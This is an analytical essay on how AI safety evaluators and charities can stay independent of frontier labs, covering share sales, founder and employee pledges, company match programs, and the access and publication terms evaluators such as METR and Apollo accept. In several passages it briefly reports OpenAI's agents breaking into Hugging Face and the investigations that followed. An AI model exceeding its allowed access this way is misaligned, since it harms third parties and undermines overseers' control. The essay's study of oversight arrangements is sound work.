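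His reply answers the objection about money better than the one about endorsement. If other investors would have paid, his cash changed little, but a venture capital firm's investment would not have signaled to idealistic engineers that people worried about AI approved of the company. Selling the shares now wouldn't undo that signal, so the endorsement objection bears mostly on whether to invest in the next lab. But investors may find it hard to speak out for as long as they hold the shares, and selling could make it easier. As a simple partial remedy, the critic suggested that investors publish their concerns about a company before they buy, so that prospective employees could read them and hold the executives to account.

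A funder could also get much of the effect of mission hedging by owning shares in chipmakers and cloud companies instead of the lab its grantees examine, though it would give up the extra growth of a single successful lab.

Tallinn's policy also depends on being able to sell. The critic noted that grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives, had risen from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and asked why they weren't larger, given his wealth. Tallinn answered that the list covered only about half of his giving and that he was short of assets he could turn into cash. Anthropic's stock market listing removes most of that difficulty for anyone following such a policy with its shares, and gives outsiders a fair way to check whether they spend the proceeds as promised.

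### Whether small shareholders have influence to lose

A funder might keep its shares in the hope of influencing the lab. In early 2024 three American foundations (the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation) bought just under 250,000 Anthropic shares from the FTX estate for $7.5 million, for the same reason. They hoped for regular conversations with the company, and their main request was that workers should have a say when employers introduce AI. They got no special agreement or contractual rights. Mike Kubzansky of the Omidyar Network, who organized the purchase, told ImpactAlpha that they were "under no illusions" about how much influence the shares would bring. Other foundations had declined to take part because they doubted that such a well-funded company needed their money.

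The economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared "exit" (selling shares or boycotting products) with "voice" (voting and pressing the company to change). Suppose a company could prevent $100 million of harm by spending $40 million. An investor who owns a thousandth of one percent of the company would lose $400 from this spending. If her vote decided the matter, she would vote for it as long as she valued each dollar of net benefit to society at even a thousandth of a cent. So when most shareholders care even slightly about others, a vote produces the best result for society. If she sells instead, someone who doesn't care buys her shares at a slightly lower price, with little effect on the company. Selling produces the best result only if everyone cares a good deal. When most shareholders are purely selfish, exit does more good than voice, though neither generally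 produces the best result.

The case for keeping shares to influence a lab depends on shareholder votes deciding what the company does, and at Anthropic they don't. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. The Moskovitz and Tuna stake, at about half a percent of all shares, would carry roughly a quarter of a percent of those votes. Under the same structure, a separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board.

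Selling would barely hurt Anthropic either, since other investors would buy half a percent of its shares at close to the market price. A funder with a stake this small has little leverage over the lab, whether it sells or votes its shares. The reason to sell is to give the funder more freedom and make the people it pays more credible.

A shareholder who gives up shares could lose personal influence. Moskovitz's place as a board observer probably gave him more chance to persuade than his votes could. But an early investor who attends board meetings is in a very different position from a foundation that buys shares on the market. People can also get a hearing without owning shares. METR, for example, has employees working inside Anthropic and receives no money from it.

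The purchase was mainly a good investment for the three foundations. If they kept the shares, the $7.5 million they invested was worth about $207 million at the listing price. The Ford Foundation's stake would be about $138 million, less than 1 percent of its $16 billion in assets. A fall in Anthropic's share price would therefore not change the foundation's grants much, so selling would do little to make it more independent. All three foundations said they were ready to sell if Anthropic did not live up to its stated values, but with so few shares, the main effect of selling would be publicity.

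### The Ford Foundation's exit from Ford Motor

The Ford Foundation once depended much more heavily on a single company. Edsel Ford set it up in 1936, and after he and his father Henry died in the 1940s, it owned about 90 percent of Ford Motor's shares. Its shares carried no votes, and the family kept the voting shares. The foundation therefore had almost all the financial interest in the company but no formal say in running it, a more extreme version of an Anthropic shareholder's position.

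The Ford Foundation also had no public market for its shares, because Ford Motor was a private company. In January 1956 the foundation sold 10.2 million shares to the public at $64.50 each, the largest offering of its kind up to then. It kept selling and disposed of its last Ford shares in 1974.

The slow sale let the foundation diversify without flooding the market, but its budget kept rising and falling with the car company in the meantime. This dependence mattered less than it would for an AI safety funder, because the foundation wasn't paying people to judge whether Ford cars were safe.

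After selling its last Ford shares, the foundation could displease the family without risking its endowment. Henry Ford II, Edsel's son, resigned as a trustee soon afterwards, and his letter embarrassed the foundation by complaining that it had too little regard for the capitalism that had paid for it.

Few holders of lab shares would need 18 years to sell them. Anthropic found buyers for 980 million shares in a single offering, and the couple's nonprofit has perhaps 89 million. Once any restrictions from the listing expire, the nonprofit could probably sell its shares within a year or two without much effect on the price. If it published its sales schedule in advance, AI safety groups would know when their budgets would stop depending on Anthropic.

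## Donation pledges by lab founders and employees

Donating lab shares transfers a financial interest in the lab's success from the donor to the recipient. Suppose an Anthropic employee with $10 million of shares gives half of them to a nonprofit, and the company adds three shares for each one given, as it does for longer-serving staff. The employee's stake falls by $5 million, but the nonprofit receives $20 million of Anthropic shares, and its budget rises and falls with the share price until it sells them.

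A pledge can therefore reduce a donor's dependence on a lab while increasing a safety organization's. The result depends on how much control the donor gives up and how soon the shares are sold.

### How much the donors have promised

Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion a year in new giving assumes that donors spend a tenth of their $370 billion annually. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, quotes the grantmaker's chief executive, Alexander Berger, comparing the $37 billion to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would still be less than a tenth of American giving. The 10 percent rate is generous, since American law generally requires private foundations to pay out only about 5 percent of their investments a year. At 5 percent, the estimate falls to $18.5 billion.

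Anthropic's part of the money will come through several channels. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports an estimate by TechCrunch, a technology news site, of what three of them were worth at $95 a share. At the listing price of $83, and with the founders' pledges added, the sums are:

| Commitment | Value at $83 a share | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | Each founder |
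| Employees' pledged shares | about $20 billion | Each employee |
| Company match on those shares | about $46 billion | Follows the employees' gifts |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | about $70 billion | Anthropic |

The total, all in shares, is about $248 billion, or roughly 17 percent of the company. This is close to the roughly 20 percent in Anthropic's announcement, which Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes. The shares in the last three rows together lost about $12 billion in value between the first day of trading and the following Monday.

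### A public promise

The founders' pledge of 80 percent leaves the most control with the donors. If $112 billion is 80 percent of their equity, the seven founders own about $140 billion, or $20 billion each if they hold equal amounts. A founder who kept the promise in full would still have about $4 billion in Anthropic, enough to make them care what an evaluator publishes. Until the founders hand over the shares, their financial interest in the company is as large as if they had pledged nothing.

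Giving the shares away wouldn't necessarily weaken their control of Anthropic either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), their 50.1 percent of the votes comes from a single special share that has no claim on the company's profits.

The founders' pledges don't bind them. Canelakes reports that Anthropic described the pledges to investors as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Companies use such language to stop investors from relying on a promise, so it isn't evidence that the founders mean to break theirs. But a nonprofit that hired staff because it expected the money would have no claim if the money never came.

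Past donors' behavior gives mixed grounds for confidence in these pledges. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects people who got rich from AI to feel more urgency. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give little at first because they are busy, but that Anthropic's founders would probably follow through eventually. Eventual donations may come too late for safety organizations, whose work matters most while companies are still building the most dangerous systems.

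A pledge can also make the field depend on the labs' founders even if they never pay, if other donors conclude that lab fortunes will soon cover AI safety and give elsewhere. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new diseases at the nonprofit SecureBio, argued instead that if a large amount of money is coming, a dollar given before it arrives is worth more, and planned to time donations accordingly.

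One participant in an online discussion of the listing proposed a project to make the founders' pledges legally binding, but acknowledged that the subject was sensitive. A founder could do this by signing an agreement to give a fixed number of shares to a named charity. American courts enforce such agreements inconsistently, but are more likely to do so when the charity has acted in reliance on them. The founders haven't named recipients, but a founder could name a new foundation or a donor-advised fund. This would commit the founder to giving the money away while still letting them choose causes later.

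### Donor-advised funds and the company match

An employee who puts shares into a donor-advised fund can't take them back. The charity that runs the account owns them and has the final say over grants, but it nearly always follows the donor's advice, so the employee keeps most of the influence over where the money goes. Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, including Daffy.

Donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, so money can sit in them for years after the donor has taken the tax deduction. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, told Pollard that people who work in AI are already giving and would give faster than earlier generations. Nash has a commercial interest in this claim because Daffy offers donor-advised funds, and the main test of his prediction will come only when employees are free to sell or donate most of their shares.

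A nonprofit that wants to avoid lab money has to find out who is giving through donor-advised funds. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It could still receive a grant from a donor-advised fund without learning whose account the money came from. The simplest safeguard is to refuse grants from these funds unless the charity running the account confirms that the donor doesn't work at a lab.

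About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation match. Canelakes, citing plan documents that Anthropic filed with its S-1, reports that the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer ones. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion at $95 a share, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion. Those figures imply an average match of 2.3 to one, which means longer-serving employees made about two thirds of the pledges by value.

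Anthropic therefore contributes 70 cents of every dollar that reaches charity this way, and at the three-to-one rate it adds $3 million to one engineer's gift of $1 million. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match, because the company issues new shares to pay for it. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors before the listing included a large non-cash expense for this giving.

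Pollard reports that Anthropic pays the match in Class N shares, which give a charity no vote in the company. They generally turn into ordinary shares when the holder sells them to an outsider, so the charity can sell them like any others once restrictions end.

The match also gives employees a reason to hold on to their shares. It applies to pledged shares, so an employee who sold them and gave the cash would presumably lose the match. With a three-to-one match, that would cut the total donation by three quarters. Any prompt sale would therefore have to be made by the recipient.

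### When employees can sell or give their shares

Holders of most Anthropic shares agreed not to sell them for a period after the listing, an arrangement known as a lock-up. The restrictions lift in stages, counted from the prospectus of 18 November 2026. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the amounts for the early releases, and Canelakes the final dates:

| Date | What holders may sell |
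|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million shares held by employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million more shares |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million more |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million more |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million more |
| Second full trading day after Anthropic's results for 2026 | About 1.7 billion more |
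| 17 May 2027 at the latest | Most holders' remaining shares; part of the founders' shares at around this date |
| 18 November 2027 at the latest | The founders' remaining shares |

The 180-day limit for most holders may end early, after Anthropic reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. The founders' 365-day limit may also end early, after the company reports its third-quarter results.

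Anthropic's filing capped employees' first-day sales at 10 percent of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Large gifts from employees will mostly have to wait until spring. Founders' money will mostly come later still, so an organization that needs to pay salaries in 2027 shouldn't count on it.

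The releases also affect what the gifts will be worth. By early February, holders will be free to sell about 1.6 billion shares that were not part of the offering, more than were sold in it. If many holders sell at once, the price may fall just before employees can make their gifts.

### Foundations and company funds that keep the shares

A foundation that owns lab shares is a separate legal body, and its donors can't simply take the money back. But if the foundation keeps the shares, everyone it funds depends on the lab.

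The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is the largest example. Its stake of about 26 percent was worth around $220 billion in the spring of 2026, which would be well over half of the $370 billion behind Ransohoff's estimate. The foundation's board may therefore matter more to the new giving than all of Anthropic's employees.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received the right to appoint the company's directors, and most of the same people then sat on both boards. The OpenAI Foundation has a smaller share of its company's profits than the Ford Foundation had when it owned most of Ford Motor, but much more power over the company. An organization funded entirely by the OpenAI Foundation would ultimately depend on OpenAI for close to 100 percent of its funding, and its funder would also be responsible for OpenAI's conduct.

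At the restructuring, the foundation committed $25 billion to health and to AI resilience, meaning work that helps society withstand harm from AI. Berger told Smith that resilience is one of the foundation's big areas and that Coefficient Giving has funded a lot of the same work. The foundation also hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on using AI against disease.

Much resilience work, such as preparing for pandemics, doesn't involve judging OpenAI, so a group doing it can take the OpenAI Foundation's money with little conflict of interest. The conflict is greater for a group that investigates OpenAI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood Research could help investigate on a grant from Coefficient Giving. If the foundation had been Redwood's main funder, it would have been paying for an investigation of the company it controls.

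Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is tied even more closely to its lab. Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit 5 percent of its shares and that its board could add another 2 percent each time the company's value rose by half above a set baseline. Canelakes puts the initial contribution at 846.8 million shares. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price, which would let the board next add shares when the price reaches about $124.50.

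The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. It ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. But a sole owner can normally appoint a company's managers and change its rules, so Anthropic has not given up control of the shares the way an employee does with a gift to a charity.

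Anthropic had not settled who would run the fund as of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), and has since promised more detail within months. Unless Anthropic lets outsiders make the fund's decisions, its board or the board's appointees will make them. The trust that elects most of the board offers some protection, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A safety organization should therefore treat a grant from this fund as money from Anthropic.

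### Giving to a body that decides alone

A donor gives up most control by giving irrevocably to an organization whose trustees choose the grants and have no obligations to the donor. The unnamed nonprofit that received Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares may be such an organization.

A grantmaking body needs more than independence on paper. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. The board later backed an end to sales in Israeli-occupied territory, and Unilever got around it by selling the Israeli business to a local company. Fortune (2026) reports that Unilever also replaced the brand's chief executive, merely informing the board, and eventually spun off its ice cream businesses. Unilever could do this despite the board's contractual rights because it owned the company. A grantmaking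 body is much safer if it owns its money outright and the donor has no power to replace its trustees or reorganize it.

An organization also doesn't decide independently if it needs the same donor again next year. Coefficient Giving's pooled funds, which seek donors giving more than $250,000 a year, choose their own grants, and Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But if Anthropic employees supplied most of a fund's income, its staff would know which grants might annoy those donors. One large gift, enough for ten years of grants, would give the staff more freedom than the same sum in yearly installments.

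### Whether donors will pass over their employer's critics

Critics expect donors from the labs to support safety work that their employers find acceptable. Transformer quoted a forum user's prediction that such donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer thought that groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, and MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superhuman AI, were unlikely to get much of the money. It expected more to go to evaluations that feed into Anthropic's safety policy and to research on making models behave.

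Many people join Anthropic because they think the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier. Someone who sincerely believes that has little reason to fund a campaign to stop the company, even after selling all their shares.

Tax law also favors research over lobbying. American donors can deduct gifts to charities but not to lobbying groups, charities may lobby only within limits, and donor-advised funds give mostly to charities. Even an employee who wanted a pause in AI development would find it cheaper to fund research than a campaign for a pause.

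The evidence so far is thin. By March 2026 Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four candidates, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who favor AI safety rules. That shows some willingness to see their own industry regulated. But Anthropic itself has given $40 million this year to a group that advocates AI safeguards, so these gifts don't show whether employees would fund something the company opposes.

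Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the branch because the grantmaker serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal is weak evidence that lab donors influence grants. Coefficient's money has come mostly from Facebook shares, and its main donor had also stopped funding MIRI and many groups unrelated to an AI pause, including Republican-leaning think tanks. Funders often avoid controversial groups even when no lab influences them.

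The best reply to the critics is that lab employees disagree with one another. Berger told Smith that Anthropic's donors are a bunch of individuals whose future giving nobody can predict. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and if half have pledged $23 billion, the average is nearly $9 million each. One percent of the total would be $230 million, six times Redwood's big 2025 grant, so a small minority of dissenters could pay for a great deal of criticism. If they did so through the match, Anthropic would be helping to pay for campaigns against itself, and its willingness to do so would be a good test of the program.

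Much of the money may also go to causes unrelated to AI. Donors who rely on GiveWell or Coefficient Giving will largely fund things like malaria nets. In July, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to grow. At least one Anthropic founder plans to give to a federal savings program for children, according to the US Treasury secretary.

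Global health charities have no need to criticize Anthropic, so lab money does little harm to their independence. But AI safety is such a small field that it could come to depend on lab money even if nearly all of that money went to other causes. One percent of $37 billion is $370 million, while Coefficient's technical safety team, the largest funder of its kind, granted a little over $140 million in 2025.

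Recipients of honestly earned shares are also unlikely to face repayment demands like those that followed FTX's collapse. But this protects only completed gifts, and the founders have not yet given the $112 billion they pledged.

### What better terms would cost the donor

Donors who want to fund scrutiny of AI labs without compromising it can help most by transferring their shares irrevocably, having them sold soon, and staying out of grants that concern their own lab.

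A donor who transfers the shares gives up the money, which for a founder might be $16 billion, and can no longer change their mind. The transfer needn't cost much in tax. Someone who gives shares to a charity pays no tax on the gain, but can generally deduct gifts of shares only up to 30 percent of a year's income, with five more years to use the rest. Giving everything at once may therefore waste some of the deduction. For a founder worth billions, that is a poor reason to wait, because they keep the full stake for as long as they delay.

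Lab staff find it harder to accept a prompt sale of donated shares, because many of them think the shares are undervalued. When Anthropic let staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers. The price had more than tripled by the listing, so donated shares sold in February would have raised less than a third as much for charity as they would have at the listing. Selling shares after they are donated doesn't reduce the donor's own wealth, but it could leave the causes they care about with much less money if the price rises, or much more if it falls.

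The founders also couldn't sell all their pledged shares at once. They pledged about 1.35 billion shares, more than the 980 million Anthropic sold in its offering. Selling them evenly over two years would mean selling about 2.7 million each trading day, compared with the 857 million traded on the first day. Employees' gifts are small enough that the charities receiving them can sell the shares within days.

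Donors who stay out of grants about their own lab give up influence in the area they know best. The philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer that he would be very enthusiastic about Anthropic employees spending their money to improve their own industry, since they are the world's experts in it. A recusal rule has to cover grants to evaluators of the lab and to campaigns to restrain it. It also has to cover grants to groups that examine the lab's competitors, because a donor can help an employer by funding scrutiny of only its rivals.

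A donor can adopt such a rule through a written agreement with the charity that runs their donor-advised fund. The donor would recommend grants only outside AI, and an independent grantmaker would direct a fixed share of the account to work on AI. The same terms should cover the company's match, which would otherwise put three times as much money under the donor's advice. Employees could still explain to the grantmaker how labs train their models, but they would have no say in whether the money went to a group that wants to shut their employer down.

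## Deciding which lab money and access to accept

A nonprofit can refuse lab employees' money, but it can't make them sell their shares or let an independent grantmaker direct their giving. A board can adopt a refusal rule at a single meeting. Deciding what the rule should cover is harder, because labs also supply models, free usage and inside information that evaluators can't get elsewhere.

### Four policies compared

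Four organizations that study or report on the labs have chosen very different rules:

| Organization | Rule on lab money | Dependence the rule leaves |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses gifts from AI companies and from frontier lab employees | Free tokens, access, and lab fortunes that reach it through other funders |
| Apollo Research | Charges labs for evaluations, but refuses other grants and investments from them | The hope of repeat business |
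| Epoch AI | Accepts money from labs | Income from the companies it tracks |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses gifts from frontier AI companies and, for now, from their employees | Lab fortunes that reach it through other funders |

METR has tightened its rule on gifts from lab employees in stages. It was once open to such gifts as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. By March 2026, the rule barred gifts from AI executives and METR's direct contacts on major risk decisions, and METR told Transformer that it was usually stricter in practice. METR now says it cannot accept donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction.

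The old cap gave weak protection. An evaluator that got half its budget from lab employees and held six months of spending in reserve would last a year if those employees all stopped giving, and its managers would know that while drafting a critical report. Excluding senior people was also an unreliable way to limit donors' power over an evaluator, because at a lab where early engineers have become very rich, a junior employee may be able to give more than an executive.

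A complete ban is simpler to apply, but expensive. At Anthropic's listing price, the average employee's pledge plus the company's match comes to about $25 million. Three such donors could have given more than METR raised in the six months to August 2026, which METR's *Updates* put at about $71 million in commitments. METR raised that much while refusing donations from lab employees, so the ban has not left it short of money. But METR is probably the best-known evaluator in the field, and a new one with the same rule would have a harder time raising money.

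METR's ban also has gaps. It covers lab employees but not people who only own lab shares. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, and the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn gives through that fund. METR also receives money from the Astralis Foundation and from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Transformer named both as likely beneficiaries of Anthropic employees' giving. If an employee gives to a Longview fund and Longview's staff choose to fund METR, the employee has neither made nor directed the grant, so the ban seems to allow it.

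METR could reasonably want that result, since the employee would have no direct way to punish it, but METR's income would still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. To prevent that, METR could ask pooled funds to pay its grants only from other donors' money. That would work only if the fund has enough other money to cover the grant and doesn't use lab money to replace what it takes from other grants.

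Apollo Research takes the opposite view of payment. Until the field finds something better, it generally asks labs to pay a fair market price for its evaluations. It refuses work where the fee depends on the outcome, and work that would misrepresent its results. It also refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from any organization it evaluates or expects to evaluate, which stops a lab from buying goodwill with a gift that requires nothing in return. (Its norms also keep staff with a financial interest in a lab away from evaluations of that lab.)

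Charging labs has advantages. When METR examines labs for free, its donors pay for a service to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It is also harder for a lab to back out of a signed contract than to withdraw a gift. The law is creating a market for paid work too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois now requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Charities are unlikely to pay for all of those audits, so many auditors will have to work on terms similar to Apollo's.

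A ban on outcome-based fees doesn't stop a lab from punishing an evaluator by paying in full and hiring someone else for its next model. Apollo also gives up little by accepting the ban, because OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) already promises never to make payment depend on results. A limit on how much income may come from any one lab would help more. Apollo's rule against grants and investments doesn't mention product sales, and Apollo now offers a monitoring product called Watcher. If a lab it evaluates became a large customer, the lab would have a second way to put pressure on Apollo.

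Taking lab money is easier to defend for Epoch AI than it would be for METR, because much of Epoch's work is data and estimates about AI that outsiders can check. Lab money can still affect what Epoch measures and who sees it first. Critics raised that concern over FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI paid Epoch to build.

The Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI and publishes Transformer, gains more independence from refusing lab money than METR does. Reporters need people at labs to talk to them, but they don't need a contract or a company laptop, and an angry lab can't stop them from publishing what an employee tells them. Tarbell says only that it does not "currently" accept gifts from lab employees, so it can change course if money runs short. Its main exposure to labs is indirect, through Transformer's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, whose main donors'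 giving probably still depends partly on a large Anthropic stake.

According to Transformer, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI were among the organizations that had published no rule on gifts from lab employees as of March. They may handle offers sensibly, but they decide when a particular person is offering a particular sum, and outsiders can't tell whether they applied a principle or needed the money. A published rule also makes a refusal less personal for the donor.

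### What drug and device studies suggest

The best evidence that a sponsor's money affects findings comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) covers 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It was published by Cochrane, an international network that combines the research on medical questions.

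In the 25 papers with usable figures, studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27 percent more likely than independent studies to report that the product worked. If 60 out of 100 independent studies favored a product, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion, based on 29 papers. Only four papers could be combined on harm, and their results were too imprecise to show whether sponsorship affected those findings.

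Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored studies and the others in how well they assigned patients to treatments at random, kept track of them or reported all their outcomes. The sponsored studies were better at blinding, or keeping patients and staff from knowing who gets which treatment, but their conclusions matched their own results less often. Checking only whether a sponsored study followed good procedure would therefore have missed the difference, which may come from choices that such checks don't cover, such as testing a drug against a weak competitor, and from generous interpretation afterwards.

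The comparison is imperfect because sponsors weren't assigned to studies at random, and companies may pay for trials of products that are more likely to work. Manufacturers also often design and write up their own trials, so many of these studies are more like a lab's internal testing than a contract with Apollo. The review is still good evidence against letting a lab pay for a judgment on its own model without strong safeguards, but it doesn't cover gifts from a lab's employees or free access. The case for refusing those depends on reasoning about incentives and about what outsiders will believe.

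AI evaluators may be more vulnerable than drug researchers because they have more discretion. Someone testing whether a model could help build a weapon decides how hard to push it, when to stop, and how to describe a borderline result. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says the science of losing control of AI is nascent and has no settled method for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment.

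Publishing the evidence would also guard against the fault that Lundh and colleagues found, because readers could compare an evaluator's conclusions with its results. They can't do that when a lab redacts most of the informative evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment of how much AI was speeding up the lab's research. The less evidence readers can see, the more they have to judge an evaluator's conclusions by who paid it and what the lab could withhold from it.

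### Dependence that remains after refusing money

METR's ban on lab money doesn't cover the free tokens it gets from labs. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, and it counts credits for using its models as one form of compensation. By that definition, an evaluator that declines a fee but accepts free tokens has still accepted compensation.

Whether to accept free tokens depends largely on what the evaluator uses them for. Tokens used to test the supplying lab's own model resemble the office that a company lends to its auditors, because they give the evaluator only the ability to do the evaluation. Tokens for general research and engineering replace something the evaluator would otherwise have to buy. METR could pay for these and keep accepting the tokens for testing each lab's own models. If it could not afford to do so every year, it could at least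 hold enough money in reserve to buy a few months of tokens at market prices, so that a lab could not stop METR's other research by closing an account.

Money from other sources can't replace access to a lab's unreleased models and internal documents, and labs have attached conditions to that access. In 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The excerpts required testers to submit publications for written approval and defined confidential information to include unreleased models and their outputs, the testers' own work and the terms of the agreement, so a tester needed permission even to publish those terms. They did allow noncommercial research publications to include results from the version of a model that OpenAI had released to the public, and most confidentiality duties ended after two years, except for trade secrets.

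Those terms still affected METR's work in 2026. METR (2026) said at the top of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. OpenAI says such reviews are meant to protect confidential information and check facts. Lawyers and engineers can do that, so it is harder to justify giving approval power to communications staff, who look after the company's reputation.

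A lab can have evidence removed from an outside review without changing the review's conclusions. In 2025 METR reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to estimate how dangerous its downloadable gpt-oss models could become if someone retrained them for harm. To explain how OpenAI had responded to its request for clear criteria about risk thresholds, METR referred to differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR (2025) did so, disclosed the edit, and said that its conclusions had not changed, but readers lost evidence about whether OpenAI had acted on METR's request.

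The same review shows why METR accepts such conditions. OpenAI adopted 8 of METR's 17 recommendations, including 5 of the 6 rated high-urgency. An outsider could have criticized the paper only after it came out. OpenAI also argued that few organizations outside the major labs had the equipment and expertise to rerun its experiments, and that a review of its methods was therefore the most useful check available.

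By autumn 2026 evaluators were asking for more access, and so accepting more dependence on labs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks appear while a lab uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees. It said it had already taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator.

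If Apollo is right, an evaluator that refuses access to protect its independence will miss the dangers it exists to find. An evaluator that accepts access is still more independent if it refuses money. METR could stop working with Anthropic and still pay its staff. A company that depended on Anthropic's fees would lose its income as well as its access, so it would have a much stronger reason to accept bad terms.

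### Terms for evaluators who work inside labs

The conditions attached to access changed a great deal within a few months:

| Arrangement | Power to stop publication | Power to change or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing before release, 2025 to June 2026 | Written approval required | OpenAI could ask for the removal of anything it considered confidential |
| METR's review for Anthropic, published 20 October 2026 | Veto | Anthropic could redact any part |
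| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | No veto | Anthropic can redact some non-public information, and METR can say that it did |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Assessors publish independently | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The October review used the old terms because METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced the new ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed the veto in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing, and that its comments had led to small changes in wording and method but not in their conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, but authors who know about a veto may leave out material that could provoke it, and readers can't detect those omissions.

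Two weeks later METR published another review of the same Anthropic report under better terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Few companies would want an evaluator to publish that about them. A single review can't prove that METR would publish something much worse, but METR did publicly question Anthropic's judgment on a central point while METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices.

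Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, less access than it gives METR and narrower rights to publish. A board considering a lab's offer should therefore look at its own contract and not rely on METR's.

OpenAI's November agreements, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), cover Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (the last two study the inner workings of AI models). Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The main improvement on the older terms is that assessors no longer need approval to publish.

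A company's power to request a delay matters because a report held back until after OpenAI releases a model, for example, can no longer affect that release. But a delay also lets a company fix a problem before the public hears of it, which is sensible when publication would help attackers. An evaluator could accept delays for that purpose, set a maximum length in advance, and reserve the right to say publicly that a finished report exists.

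Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the AI governance research organization GovAI, recommend giving the company a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would control the rest and could state whether the redactions affect its conclusions. Anthropic's terms with METR come close to this. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, see whatever company employees in similar jobs can see, and receive a reason whenever the company refuses a request.

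The last two recommendations address a company's ability to limit what an evaluator learns by restricting the evaluator's time, staff or data, even if the company then approves the report without changes. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they had to hand a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

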